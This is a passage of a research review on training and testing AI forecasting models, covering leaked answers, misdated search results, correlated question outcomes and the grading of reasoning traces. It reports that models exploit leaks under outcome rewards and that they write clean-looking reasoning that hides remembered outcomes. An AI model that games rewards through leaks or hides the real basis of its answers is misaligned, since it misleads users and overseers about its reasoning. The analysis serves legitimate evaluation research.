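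Dai and colleagues' results suggest that knowing how often different kinds of events happen helps a forecaster considerably. They trained a model with only 1 billion parameters to forecast from the question's text, without another model's forecast to start from. Its AUC was 0.650, close to the 0.661 of untrained Qwen3-32B. Some of the extra information that Turtel and colleagues found could likewise be knowledge of these frequencies.

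A stricter baseline can allow for this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) divides 3,000 Polymarket questions into groups and compares the models with the base rate in each group. In the example, that baseline would score 0.134, and a model could beat it only by distinguishing between ministers or between central banks.

A base-rate baseline depends on how finely the researcher divides the questions. If 4% of all ministers leave office, but 40% of those whose party has withdrawn its support do, both figures are base rates for a minister in the second group. To choose the right one, a model has to find the report about her party and recognise that it matters.

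## Audits of leaked answers

The checks in the previous section can miss leaked answers. A model that finds or remembers answers gives higher probabilities to the events that happen, so it beats a constant forecast even after recalibration. Researchers therefore have to look for leaks directly, and their audits have found many in tests on past questions.

A leaked answer inflates the score in a test without changing the model, but in training it also raises the reward, which makes the model more likely to repeat the behavior that found the leak. Suppose eight rollouts forecast an event that then happens. Seven give it a 40% chance, while the eighth opens a page that reveals the outcome and gives it 97%. If the reward is one minus the Brier score, the eighth gets 0.999 and the others get 0.64, so its advantage is +0.31 and theirs is −0.04. A lucky guess can get the same reward, but guessing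 fails on other questions, so the updates partly cancel. Updates from real leaks accumulate because a real leak points to the right answer every time.

### Remembered outcomes

A model can learn an outcome without seeing the question, because its training text may include news written after the event. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes memory of the outcome as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from where it would otherwise have been to the outcome. If the forecast would have had a Brier score of b without the memory, the memory improves the score by b × w(2 − w).

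Suppose the honest forecast for an event is 20% and the event happens, which gives a Brier score of 0.64. A vague memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 60%, cuts the score to 0.16. Perfect recall would lower the score only a third more than that. If the honest forecast was 90%, the same vague memory lowers the score by less than 0.01. In training, leakage would therefore give recall the largest advantage over honest reasoning on surprising outcomes that the training text covered well. A model would probably learn to state half-remembered outcomes with confidence, which can't help with events after its cutoff.

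Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, except that they removed the outcomes of resolved questions from one copy's news-style documents and left them in the other's. They randomly assigned each question between 0 and 64 of these documents. On questions with no documents, the copies scored about the same. Leaking the outcome in one document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, in 16 documents by about 0.04, and in 64 by 0.063. At 64 documents, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth, where the formula had predicted a larger improvement.

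The usual check for remembered answers compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable because a model also has more legitimate background knowledge about events near its cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four still did better on the earlier of these questions, although they could not have memorised any of the answers.

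Two better estimates of leakage have been proposed. One measures any sudden jump in errors exactly at the training cutoff, since forecasting skill without leakage should decline gradually. The other compares the audited model with a similar model whose training data can't include the answers. If the audited model's Brier score worsens by 0.06 across the cutoff and the comparison model's by 0.05, only the remaining 0.01 counts as leakage. The two models have to be well matched. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the comparison model in an audit of Qwen3.5, the estimate rose to 0.055, whereas a better-matched model had shown no significant leakage. Rewording the questions can also help detect leakage, but it doesn't measure how much the score is inflated.

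The clearest sign of leakage in a commercial model was a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, compared with forecasts that related models had made in real time. Comparing GPT-5.5 with other companies' models gave a jump of only 0.034, which was not significant. The same kind of comparison found no significant jump at the cutoffs of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Kimi-K2.6. But these comparisons could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, which is more than most of the training gains described earlier, so they could miss leakage even if it accounted for a forecasting model's whole improvement.

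### Telling a model to forget

A simpler idea is to tell the model to ignore what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 after. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The two sets of questions were about equally hard, since human forecasters' early predictions had Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both, but it closed 48% of the gap in performance between the two sets.

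The gap was larger in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. When asked to reason step by step under the instruction, these models did better on the older questions by 0.097, and the other models by 0.067. Yet 98.8% of their reasoning traces did not mention anything after the stated date. Li and colleagues conclude that the models were constructing arguments for outcomes they had learned in training. In one trace, a Gemini model cited a historical rate of 10 to 20% for lasting ceasefires, then put the chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at only 4%. That forecast is defensible, so nobody can tell from the trace alone whether memory of the outcome lowered it.

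Zhang and Stadie's objection applies here too. Some of the gap may come from background knowledge of 2023 and 2024 rather than remembered answers. Even then, the instruction would have failed, because it also ruled out using that knowledge.

*TEMPO* (2026) describes a stronger measure, which penalizes the model during training for every claim it writes that dates from after the cutoff. This should reduce open use of later facts. But a rollout that uses a remembered outcome without mentioning it avoids the penalty and can still earn the accuracy reward, so the training could produce more of the clean but misleading traces that Li and colleagues found.

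### Edited and misdated pages

Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited this feature on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They excluded pages dated after the day each question opened, collected about 39,000 pages from Google and 34,000 from DuckDuckGo, and had a language model grade each page for information from after that day. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The grader agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were by one grade.

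On 93 questions whose answers had leaked, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any of the Google pages, 0.242 when given clean pages and 0.108 when given pages that contained strong hints or the answer. The effect on a whole test would be smaller, because these questions all had known leaks.

El Lahib and colleagues found several ways that later information gets past the filter. One search returned a missile-tracking page first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. The search for a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024 returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and included no war.

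If training searches return such pages, a model can learn to look for trackers and timelines and take the latest entry as the answer. It can also learn to assume that an event missing from a timeline didn't happen. Neither habit works on a live question, because the timeline stops before the event is due.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared date-filtered searches with the results the same searches had returned while the questions were still open. From 14 September 2026, they ran searches on 150 prediction-market questions every two days, using four commercial search services, and stored the results. After the questions resolved, they repeated two of the original queries for 60 of them, with and without each service's date filter. A judge model that knew the outcomes checked the results, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from them.

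| Search results | Outcome revealed, no filter | Outcome revealed, date filter | Brier score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% of questions | – | 0.224 |
| Tavily, repeated later | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated later | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google), repeated later | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel, repeated later | 90% | No suitable filter | – |

The live results should contain no leaks, and the 10% consists mostly of false alarms and facts that were already public. Every filter that Tao and colleagues tested let leaks through. Exa's filter removed the results it could date to after the cutoff but kept the undated ones, which made up 61% of its results. The improvement with Serper's results was not statistically significant, but the other two improvements were large. The market scored 0.176 on the full set of resolved questions, so a model reading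 Exa's filtered results would have appeared far better than the market.

The differences between services matter for training because, if a developer trains with leaky search results, the reward favours the queries and sources that leak most. Gemini's score of 0.080 shows how much a model can gain from leaks even without such training.

### Rankings shaped by later events

Search rankings can reflect later events even when every page is authentic and correctly dated, as in the search for "jan 6" described earlier. Paleka and colleagues also searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

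In a test, such a ranking gives the model a hint about what will become important. In training, it can teach the model to treat an obscure topic's high ranking as a sign that something is about to happen there, but that sign is absent from live questions. The size of this effect is unknown because the repeated searches in *ForecastGym* did not separate changes in ranking from changes to the pages.

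A private archive can still leak answers, because the software that ranks its articles may have learned from later text. *FutureSim* (2026) therefore uses a Qwen ranking model that finished training in mid-2025 for questions that resolved in early 2026. Chandak and colleagues used the same ranking model, but their training questions resolved by April 2025, so its rankings for those questions could reflect how the events turned out.

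### Questions that give away their answers

The timing of a question's resolution can reveal its answer. One dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for someone who knew when they had resolved.

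A few such questions have little effect on a test score, but a model trained on them learns a rule. Suppose every training question with a distant deadline resolved yes, and the model learns to answer 95% to all of them. If only 20% of such events actually happen, the model's expected Brier score on live questions is 0.72, compared with 0.16 for always answering 20%. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

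Questions written from news articles can also leak their answers, because reporters mostly cover things that happened. One generated question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Some researchers add altered versions of their questions that resolve the other way, but Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes/no questions in one such dataset. A model trained on these questions can earn rewards by learning how the question generator's wording differs between true and false events.

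Filters meant to improve a dataset can also leak answers. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a training environment from 1,568 Polymarket events and removed those where the market was already nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. Applied literally, this rule removes strong favourites that won and keeps those that lost. If a hundred events each had a 97% favourite, the rule would remove about 97 and leave about three upsets. A model trained on the remaining events could learn to bet against near-certainties. Afifi and colleagues avoid this by setting price limits of 10% and 90%, which apply regardless of the outcome.

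### How much do trained models exploit leaks?

Most audits measure how leaks affect models that were not trained on them. They indicate how much reward a model could gain from a leak, but not how strongly training would reinforce searching for more leaks. None of the training runs described earlier compared leaky search results with clean ones while keeping everything else the same.

In the closest experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 questions, many of which contained their own answers, and the model got worse. With the leaks edited out, and the same settings and number of questions, the model improved. However, those answers were in the question, so every rollout had access to them. A leaked page that appears in only some rollouts might have a different effect, because those rollouts would keep scoring above the group's average.

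In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, 83% of the outcomes stated in the planted documents were no, and the model that read them became more inclined to answer no in general. This did little harm to its answers on the older questions but worsened its forecasts of later ones. The side effect is also relevant to training, although the model learned it by reading text rather than from a reward.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of environments built for reinforcement learning. Sixty of them returned some form of the answer to the model, most often through feedback, tool results or error messages. In a cricket-betting environment, the model's bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a calibrated market. Either memory of the matches or skill could explain the difference.

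A trained forecaster's reasoning may also take into account that the answers exist. Afifi and colleagues' model began its rollout on Trump and Iran by writing that it should avoid "outcome words" in its searches so as not to find later information. An outcome reward doesn't encourage this restraint, since a rollout that found the answer would have scored higher, and only the filters were there to prevent that.

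### Splits, archives and filters

Training on earlier events and testing on later ones keeps knowledge gained in training out of the test. Ye, Wang and colleagues split their data this way by whole events. Their training events opened and closed between June 2025 and February 2026, and their test events between March and May 2026. They excluded any event that crossed the boundary.

A time-ordered split doesn't remove leaks within either period. If training and testing use the same search tools, a model that has learned to find leaks will do well on the later test too. Afifi and colleagues used the same tools and filters for both, but their model's Brier score of 0.254 makes widespread leakage unlikely, because a model that regularly found answers should have scored far better.

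Frozen archives prevent later edits from reaching the model. *Forecast-Dojo* contains 18.8 million news articles, but usually dates them by the publication or modification date given on the page, which can be wrong. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a safer rule that uses the date on which the archive's software saved each article, rather than the articles' own dates, which ranged from 1995 to 2029. None of the 10,000 articles retrieved under this rule had been saved after the forecast date, which confirms that the rule was followed. An article's text can't report events from after the day it was saved.

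An archive can't remove what a model has already memorized, and news articles don't contain everything a forecaster needs. Tao and colleagues found that some of the missing evidence in their test was in sales figures and data dashboards. Their method of recording live searches preserves the original rankings as well as the pages, and cost only about $130 for more than 14,000 requests. But the recordings cover only queries chosen in advance and can't return what a different search would have found, which limits their use for teaching a model to search.

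Judge models allow more freedom because they check live search results one at a time. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a date filter can't handle a page such as a share's price history on Yahoo Finance, because the address is old but the table runs to the present. The paper's judge removes results that contain later information or reveal the answer. On 61 past questions, five models scored between 48 and 69 points out of 100 with the open web, and between 23 and 35 with the judge.

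Some of that drop may come from removing legitimate evidence. The judge is shown the true answer, and Chai and colleagues acknowledge that it can block an early article that strongly hints at that answer. This would be harmful in training. Suppose five early reports suggest that a vote will pass and five that it will fail. The judge may remove some of the five that turn out to be right. The remaining reports then lean the wrong way whether the vote passes or fails, and an outcome reward teaches the model to predict the opposite of what its evidence suggests.

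Afifi and colleagues give their judge only the question and the forecast date. This judge made no mistakes on a set of labelled examples, while the four others they tried tended to reject valid evidence. But even a correct rejection can leak information. When Claude Opus 4.5 tried to open a page about US-Iran negotiations, the error message showed that the page contained the date 18 June 2026, a week after the forecast date. A model could learn to treat such messages as a sign that something had happened. A message without the date or the reason would reveal less.

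### Training on unresolved questions

The most thorough remedy is to train on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each evening at 20:00, the models searched the web and forecast up to 500 questions due to resolve the next day. At 20:30 the following evening, the system collected the outcomes, calculated rewards from the Brier score and updated the models. After eight days, Han and colleagues tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration had generally improved with training.

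No model can remember or look up an outcome that doesn't exist yet, so improvement on such questions is good evidence that an outcome reward can improve forecasts without leaks. It is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because many questions came from templates, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a two-degree range. A model can improve on these by learning that questions about narrow ranges usually resolve no. The trained models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which is harder to explain this way.

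Models trained on live questions can still take other shortcuts. Han and colleagues didn't block prediction-market sites, so their models could learn to find a market price and copy it. The price is public when the model makes its forecast, so this isn't leakage, but it would teach the model little about weighing evidence. The system also discarded the roughly 36% of questions that had no available outcome at the scheduled time. Delayed and cancelled events are more likely to be in this group, so the model learns mostly from events that happen on schedule.

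Waiting for answers also limits which questions a model can train on. If the model is updated daily, the reward for a three-month forecast arrives when the version that made it is about 90 updates old. The long-range questions that many users care about are therefore the hardest to train on without using past questions whose answers are already known.

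## Questions whose outcomes are correlated

Even if no answers have leaked into the training set, training can reward a model hundreds of times for one piece of luck, because an election, a war or a market fall settles many questions at once. Suppose an election in Norland is a toss-up and 200 training questions depend on it. Each has an 80% chance of resolving yes if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses, so the right forecast for each is 50%. In some rollouts, the model assumes the opposition will win and answers 80%.

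If the opposition wins, rollouts that assumed it would win have an average Brier score of 0.16, against 0.25 for rollouts that answered 50%, and GRPO reinforces the former on about 160 of the 200 questions. If the opposition loses, the same rollouts average 0.52. The average over the two results is 0.34, which is 0.09 worse than answering 50%. If each question depended on a different election, the opposition would lose about half of them, and the rewards would favor answering 50% on average. With only one election, the rewards reflect only one of the two results.

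If the model learns only that Norland's opposition won, it has learned a true fact that may help with later questions. The harm would come from learning a general rule that happened to fit, such as that governments lose elections or that a likely result can be treated as certain. Two hundred questions would then seem to support the rule, although only one election had tested it.

### How much correlated questions are worth

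The design effect, a formula from survey statistics, measures how much precision is lost in this way. Suppose questions come in clusters of m, and the scores on any two questions in a cluster have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average score is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be if the questions were independent. Dividing the number of questions by this factor gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. For 10,000 questions in clusters of 50 with ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so they carry the information of about 1,700 independent questions.

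| 10,000 questions, ρ = 0.1 | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clusters of 10 | 1.9 | 5,300 |
| 200 clusters of 50 | 5.9 | 1,700 |
| 20 clusters of 500 | 50.9 | 200 |

Writing more questions about the same events adds little information. With 200 clusters, going from 50 to 100 questions per cluster raises the equivalent number of independent questions from 1,700 to only 1,800, while doubling the number of clusters instead raises it to 3,400.

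The correlation between scores depends on the forecasts as well as the events. A model that answers 50% to every Norland question scores 0.25 on each of them whoever wins, but one that assumes an opposition victory will do either well or badly on most of them, depending on who wins.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and measurements from other kinds of tests vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated a correlation of 0.74 between variants of the same school mathematics problem, but only 0.037 between programming tasks from the same software project. In clusters of 50, 10,000 questions would be as informative as about 270 independent ones at the first correlation and about 3,600 at the second. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages tripled after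 allowing for the shared passages, so the test is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

The formula describes the noise in an average, so it applies directly to test scores but is only a rough guide to training. If it also holds for differences between two forecasters' scores, the number of questions needed to distinguish a forecast of 30% from one of 35% rises from 1,340 when the questions are independent to about 7,900 when they come in clusters of 50 with ρ = 0.1.

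### Where training sets create correlation

Questions generated from the same news article can have correlated outcomes. Chandak and colleagues had a model write three questions for each of about 248,000 articles, and 39% of the articles produced more than one valid question. They kept only the best one from each article, partly to keep the data varied. Questions from different articles can still be correlated, because the articles came from five international outlets that often report the same events. The remaining 52,000 questions resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, a period with only one US presidential election.

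Asking about one event on several dates also creates clusters. If the scores on one event had a correlation of 0.8, AlphaBet's 3,965 training tasks on 1,028 events would provide about as much information as 1,200 independent tasks. The extra dates still helped, probably because each one gave the model different news to interpret.

Long-running events could dominate such a training set. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues therefore let the number of forecast dates per event grow only with the square root of the number of available days, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. An event with 81 available days gets nine dates.

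The outcomes of questions written from the same template can share a cause even when the questions concern different companies or countries. Paleka and colleagues count 509 questions drawn from stock prices among the 6,402 in the benchmark ForecastBench, all asking whether a price will be higher on a later date. A market fall would make "no" a more likely answer to most of the questions covering that period.

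All the questions from a training period can form one large cluster, as in the economic boom that Lee and colleagues describe. A model might learn during a boom that forecasts of growth usually come true, and the outcomes of thousands of questions about jobs, sales and share prices would confirm it. Generating more questions from the same months can't correct this. Paleka and colleagues note that the period available for testing new models is shrinking, because developers release models sooner after their knowledge cutoffs and replace them faster. The same limit applies to training on events after the cutoff.

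### Picking the best scorer

Correlated questions also make it harder to choose between forecasters. Contests can reward distorted forecasts even when outcomes are independent. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five numerical questions and a contestant who knew the true probability distribution for each. She finished in the top three of a field of about 30 in 13.5% of the simulations when she reported those distributions honestly, 16.2% when she distorted her forecast on one question, and 17.3% when she distorted two. The distortions worsened her expected score but made it more variable, which raised her chance of scoring well enough to finish in the top three.

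They also simulated a tournament with ten yes/no questions. The contestants most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and moved their answer to 0% or 100% at random. Even unskilled forecasters reached the top five more often than skilled ones who answered honestly. Such gambling helps less as the number of questions grows, because the luck averages out.

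When many questions depend on the same event, luck doesn't average out across them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model asked in September 2024 to forecast US politics in 2025, including whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under a Republican and a Democratic president and averages the two. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain has a worse expected score but a much better chance of an outstanding score across all the questions.

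They illustrate this with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, the visible coins each have a two-thirds chance of heads; if it lands tails, they each have a one-third chance. One forecaster always answers two thirds, another always answers one third, and an honest one always answers one half. The honest forecaster has the best expected score, but over 100 visible flips, one of the other two beats her about 96% of the time. More flips make her even less likely to win.

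The same problem could arise when developers choose between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Ye and colleagues chose AlphaBet's checkpoint using events that closed in January and February 2026. If one outcome settled many of the questions in such a set, a checkpoint that happened to favor that outcome could score higher than a better forecaster.

Neither paper tested this extension to checkpoints, so it is an inference. It doesn't require a model to gamble deliberately. Sempere and Lawsen note that distorted forecasting can also spread because the people who happen to practise it rise to the top.

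For example, suppose two checkpoints forecast equally well, and the difference between their scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.1. On 1,000 independent questions, a lead of 0.008 would be 2.5 standard errors and would look convincing. If the questions came in clusters of 50 with ρ = 0.1, the same lead would be only about one standard error.

The effect may be weaker for current models than for the imagined forecasters. Paleka and colleagues doubt that models are consistent enough to apply one belief across many questions, and checkpoints from the same training run may differ little in their beliefs. Ye and colleagues also tested the chosen checkpoint on later events, so luck in the selection didn't inflate the reported score. Luck could still have led them to choose a worse checkpoint.

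### Errors shared between models

Using several models would provide some protection if they made different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions without news articles. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models probably already knew. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single noisy forecaster.

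However, scoring all the models against the same outcomes creates much of this correlation by itself. If one forecaster always answers 30% and another always answers 60%, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1. Even if two forecasters answer at random, independently of each other and with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors have a correlation of 0.84 when 30% of the questions resolve yes. Spiro's figure of 0.77 therefore doesn't by itself show that the models share mistaken beliefs.

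Their average errors are better evidence of this. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The overestimate also varied by topic, from 7 points on geopolitical questions to 25 points on technology questions, although there were only 24 technology questions.

Spiro compared different models on the same question, but the design effect in a training set depends on how one model's scores vary together across questions, so the study can't provide a value for ρ. It also involved no training, so it can't show that outcome rewards strengthen shared beliefs. It does suggest that starting from another company's model, or averaging several models, may not remove a mistaken belief about a major event. If several groups train on the same months and their models come to agree, this may be because the models started with a shared belief that happened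 to match the outcomes in those months.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to sample by cluster, such as by using one question per event. This loses little when the questions in a cluster are nearly identical, but it discards useful information when their correlation is low. In the example of 200 clusters of 50 with ρ = 0.1, it would leave 200 independent questions instead of the equivalent of 1,700. A developer could instead keep all the questions and spread each cluster over many updates. No single update would then depend on one election, but that election's total effect on the model would be about the same.

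Weighting keeps every question but limits the influence of large clusters. One option is to divide each question's weight by its cluster's design effect. With ρ = 0.1, an election that settles 500 questions would then have less than three times the influence of an event that settles five, instead of 100 times. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), which scores forecasts on 3,171 questions from 39 papers, goes further by averaging the errors within each paper and then giving every paper equal weight.

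Both sampling and weighting require the developer to know which questions have correlated outcomes. This is easy for questions from one article but harder for a question about tariffs that depends on both an election and a court ruling. Neither method adds new events, so a model trained only on questions from an economic boom would still have no training examples from a recession.

A longer training window would add new events. Lee and colleagues explain that an older model has a longer period after its cutoff to learn from, but is less capable and has outdated background knowledge. They suggest also using earlier events that a model recalls poorly, or invented events that contradict what happened. But even vague recall can leak an outcome, so a longer window may reduce correlation while increasing leakage.

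*Forecast-Dojo* keeps all questions about an event on the same side of the split between training and test data. This doesn't reduce correlation within the training set, and a war can still settle questions about different events on both sides. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several periods with different forecast dates as well as different resolution dates, because forecasts made in September 2024 about January and June 2025 would still depend on the same election. With periods separated this way, a forecaster that relies on lucky bets would have to be lucky in each one to keep scoring well.

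Confidence intervals should also allow for clusters. For comparing two models, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and calculating a clustered standard error from those differences. An unexpected election result that worsens both models' scores equally then has no effect on the comparison. Ye and colleagues calculated AlphaBet's intervals by resampling whole events. Its Brier score of 0.626 on 797 forecasts of 230 events had a 95% interval from 0.574 to 0.677. Even this interval may be too narrow, because resampling by event treats two events as independent even if the same war affected both.

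These methods fail when there are very few clusters. Qiu found that 95% intervals based on resampling whole clusters contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten groups of mathematics problems. With programming tasks from two software projects, the figure was 53%, and with one project it was zero. A forecasting test dominated by one election resembles the single-project case, because resampling its questions can't show how the model would have scored if the other side had won.

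Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results and uses it to widen the ordinary intervals. When each model's score was its average success on a single attempt, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time in the tests with concentrated sources. A forecasting developer could do the same with results from earlier periods if those periods included several elections, wars or market falls.

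## Studies of the reasoning behind correct and incorrect forecasts

An outcome reward can teach sound reasoning only if sound reasoning usually scores better than unsound reasoning. Several studies have looked for this link by grading the research and arguments behind forecasts separately from the forecasts. Even a strong link would leave doubt about whether the written argument produced the forecast, because a model can choose a probability first and then write an argument to match.

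### Sources and key events

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 345 resolved questions, 97 from Polymarket and 248 generated from news. The model usually forecasts as of a date halfway through the question's life and can search only articles from before that date. The benchmark scores the model's answer, evidence and reasoning separately.

Scoring the evidence and reasoning requires a reference, which two agents build after a question resolves. The first collects articles and explains how the outcome came about. The second turns that explanation into a graph of dated events linked by cause and effect, and estimates how strongly each event influenced the outcome.

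Source precision is the share of the model's sources that also appear in this collection of articles. Key-event recall is the share of the five most influential events that the model included in its own graph. An event counts as included if the model's version has similar wording and a date within seven days. For example, if a model used eight articles, five of them in the collection, and included one of the five events, its source precision would be 62.5% and its key-event recall would be 20%.

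Chi and colleagues tested six models on up to 120 of the questions and compared the correct answers with the incorrect ones:

| Condition | Recall, correct | Recall, incorrect | Source precision, correct | Source precision, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, no search | 5.1% | 4.7% | – | – |
| Search, no graph | – | – | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and graph | 10.8% | 8.0% | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and graph, one day before the question resolved | 15.0% | 12.9% | 70.1% | 64.8% |

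Correct answers came with clearly better sources than incorrect ones only when the models both searched and drew a graph. Without search, correct and incorrect answers had almost the same recall of key events. Even with search, the difference was about one key event for every seven questions.

The gap in source precision also varied widely between models. It was 29.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, but DeepSeek V4 Flash used slightly better sources for its incorrect answers. The gap in recall was small but positive for all six models, so that gap isn't only due to stronger models doing better on both measures.

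Differences between questions could still explain Chi and colleagues' result. If the decisive event has already happened and been widely reported, a model will easily find both the right articles and the right answer. GRPO compares rollouts on the same question, so what matters for training is whether the rollout with better sources also tends to score better on that question. Their comparison pools different questions, so it can't show this.

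The reference may also be biased towards correct answers, because the agents that built it knew the outcome. Suppose the Norland health minister's party has withdrawn its support, but the prime minister still backs her. The reference explanation will probably emphasise the prime minister's backing if she stays and the party's withdrawal if she goes. A trace that emphasised the same factor will then look better reasoned than one that emphasised the other, even if both weighed the evidence equally carefully.

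Human annotators checked 492 of the reference events and accepted 68.3% of them. They rejected 23.0% for factual errors, most often because the cited article didn't support the event, and left the rest undecided. They did not check every causal link. Random factual errors would tend to hide a real difference between correct and incorrect answers, but the bias from knowing the outcome could create a false one.

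Drawing a graph in addition to searching lowered average accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4% and worsened the Brier scores of all six models. One day before the questions resolved, GPT-4o recalled nearly as many key events as Gemini 3 Pro (12.6% against 13.3%) but answered only 66.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 79.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Chi and colleagues suggest that the models' main weakness is turning evidence into a probability, which Ye and colleagues call the reporting gap.

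A model can also be right without using any evidence. GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the 120 questions correctly with neither search nor a graph. Chi and colleagues removed the 65 questions that had opened before the model's knowledge cutoff in August 2025, and its accuracy on the remaining 55 was 52.7%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 83% on the removed questions.

Chi and colleagues attribute the fall to memorised facts. But they removed questions by opening date, and most of the benchmark's questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, so some of the fall may reflect background knowledge rather than remembered answers. Zhang and Stadie warn of this problem in such comparisons. The removed questions may also have been easier, and with only 55 questions left, the standard error is almost seven points.

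### Traces with errors

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* audits 150 traces that leading models wrote on 30 Polymarket questions. The questions had not yet resolved, so leaked answers cannot explain the results. The researchers verified errors by hand. The models' common faults included overstating the evidence, reasoning illogically and changing a probability without sufficient support.

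Forecasts were correct about as often when the reasoning trace contained errors as when it did not. The paper concludes that errors in the forecasting process cannot be detected from outcomes. If so, an outcome reward would not favour sound traces over faulty ones.

Thirty questions are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose half the traces contained errors and about 70% of forecasts were correct. If the 150 traces were independent, the difference in accuracy between the two groups would have a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the audit could reliably detect only a difference of 15 points or more.

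The traces are not independent, however, because there are about five for each question. In the worst case, all five agree on the answer and either all or none contain errors. The audit is then only as informative as 30 independent traces, and it could reliably detect only a difference of about 33 points or more. Careful reasoning could raise accuracy by ten points, enough to give training a clear signal, and the audit would probably not detect the difference.

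Accuracy also hides overconfidence, as it did in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a 60% chance. Forecasts of 60% and 100% are both right 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40. If a model reached 100% by overstating its evidence, an audit that measured only accuracy would not detect the harm from that error.

### Reasoning scores from a judge model

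Yang and colleagues also used a judge model to grade the reasoning behind forecasts from their benchmark, Prophet Arena. The judge scored each forecast from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: the choice of sources, the extraction of evidence from them, the synthesis of that evidence into an argument, the match between the argument and the stated probability, and the recognition of uncertainty. People who did not know the judge's scores graded 170 of the forecasts with the same rubric. On each dimension, the average difference between their scores and the judge's was less than half a point.

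| Model | Synthesis | Average of five dimensions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.14 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.93 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.19 | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.29 | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The models with the best and worst reasoning scores also made the best and worst forecasts, respectively. The pattern is less clear for the three models in between. Gemini ranks second on reasoning but fourth on Brier score, and the three models' average reasoning scores differ by only 0.16, which is well within the possible disagreement between the judge and people.

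GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same on extracting evidence, but GPT-5 scored 0.95 points higher on synthesis. Yang and colleagues infer that once models are good at finding and extracting evidence, further improvement depends mainly on how well they reason with it.

However, the comparison is between models rather than between good and bad forecasts. A more capable model may write better arguments and make better forecasts without the arguments improving the forecasts. The models also saw the market price, and in a separate test their forecasts were only slightly worse with the price alone than with the price and news. A model could therefore get a good Brier score by staying close to the market price, which itself scored 0.187, even if its argument was poor.

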